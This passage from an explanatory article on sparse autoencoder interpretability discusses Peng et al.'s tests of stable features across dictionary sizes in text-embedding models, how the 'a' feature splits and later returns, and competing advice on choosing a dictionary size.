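Peng and his co-authors tested their predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and a model based on Llama. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 elements on vectors from 90 million texts. The earlier table of matches came from the Gemini model. The Llama-based model gave similar results, with 69 per cent of the elements in its 4,096-element dictionary having a match in every larger one. A match required a similarity of at least 0.7. Chance can't explain these matches, because the earlier formula gives a best match of only about 0.09 among 131,072 random directions in the Gemini model's 3,072 dimensions.

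Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their elements. With principal component analysis, the median overlap was 1 per cent and the maximum was 15 per cent. One of the five collections contained the other four, so some pairs of autoencoders were trained on some of the same texts. The data for principal component analysis overlapped in the same way, but its directions rarely matched.

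The theory also predicts that a broad feature that disappears through feature splitting as a dictionary grows should return when the dictionary becomes large enough. The authors tested this with the beginnings of words. For each dictionary, the table shows how often the element for "a" was active on four kinds of words beginning with that letter.

| Dictionary size | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
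|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 elements, separate elements had replaced the general "a" element for most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Each of these elements mixed the direction for its own two letters with the general direction for "a". In the largest dictionary, the general element had returned alongside the narrower ones. If all features behaved like this, splitting would be a temporary effect of increasing dictionary size, not evidence against a fixed set of features.

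But the largest dictionary also used 128 active elements per input, compared with 32 for the 2,048-element dictionary. The effect disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had as many active elements as the largest ones. This suggests that much of the splitting came from too tight a limit on active elements, as we would expect from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on L0. It also makes the original result weaker evidence about dictionary size.

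The authors had no independent list of the true features, so they used the elements of their largest dictionary as stand-ins. The stable elements suggest that dictionaries share a common core, but they don't show that the rest of each dictionary will become stable, or that the total is finite. The theory has so far been tested only on vectors for whole texts. Its authors say the next step is to test it on the activations inside language models, which Conjecture and most later researchers studied.

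### Choosing a size for a purpose

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al.) recommends trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng et al.) instead recommends larger dictionaries with a suitable number of active elements, in the hope that combinations will separate into stable features.

The advice conflicts less than it seems to. Someone who wants to detect words beginning with "a" could use the dictionary of 512 elements, which does almost as well as one 256 times as large, but would need a larger one to also tell "ab" from "ap". Both choices could be right even if the model has a fixed set of features, because the two tasks need different parts of that set. Bricken and colleagues similarly suggest that, for large models, a researcher might use a small dictionary for an overview and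 a larger one to examine the details.

A task can also provide a test that doesn't require the true features. Makelov and colleagues counted how many elements they had to change to replace a name. They could change some of the model's answers by editing two to six elements when the autoencoders were trained on the task's own sentences, but often needed 32 or more when the autoencoders were trained on general text. A researcher could compare dictionary sizes in the same way, but the best size for editing names might be a poor choice for someone who needs a complete list of what the model represents.
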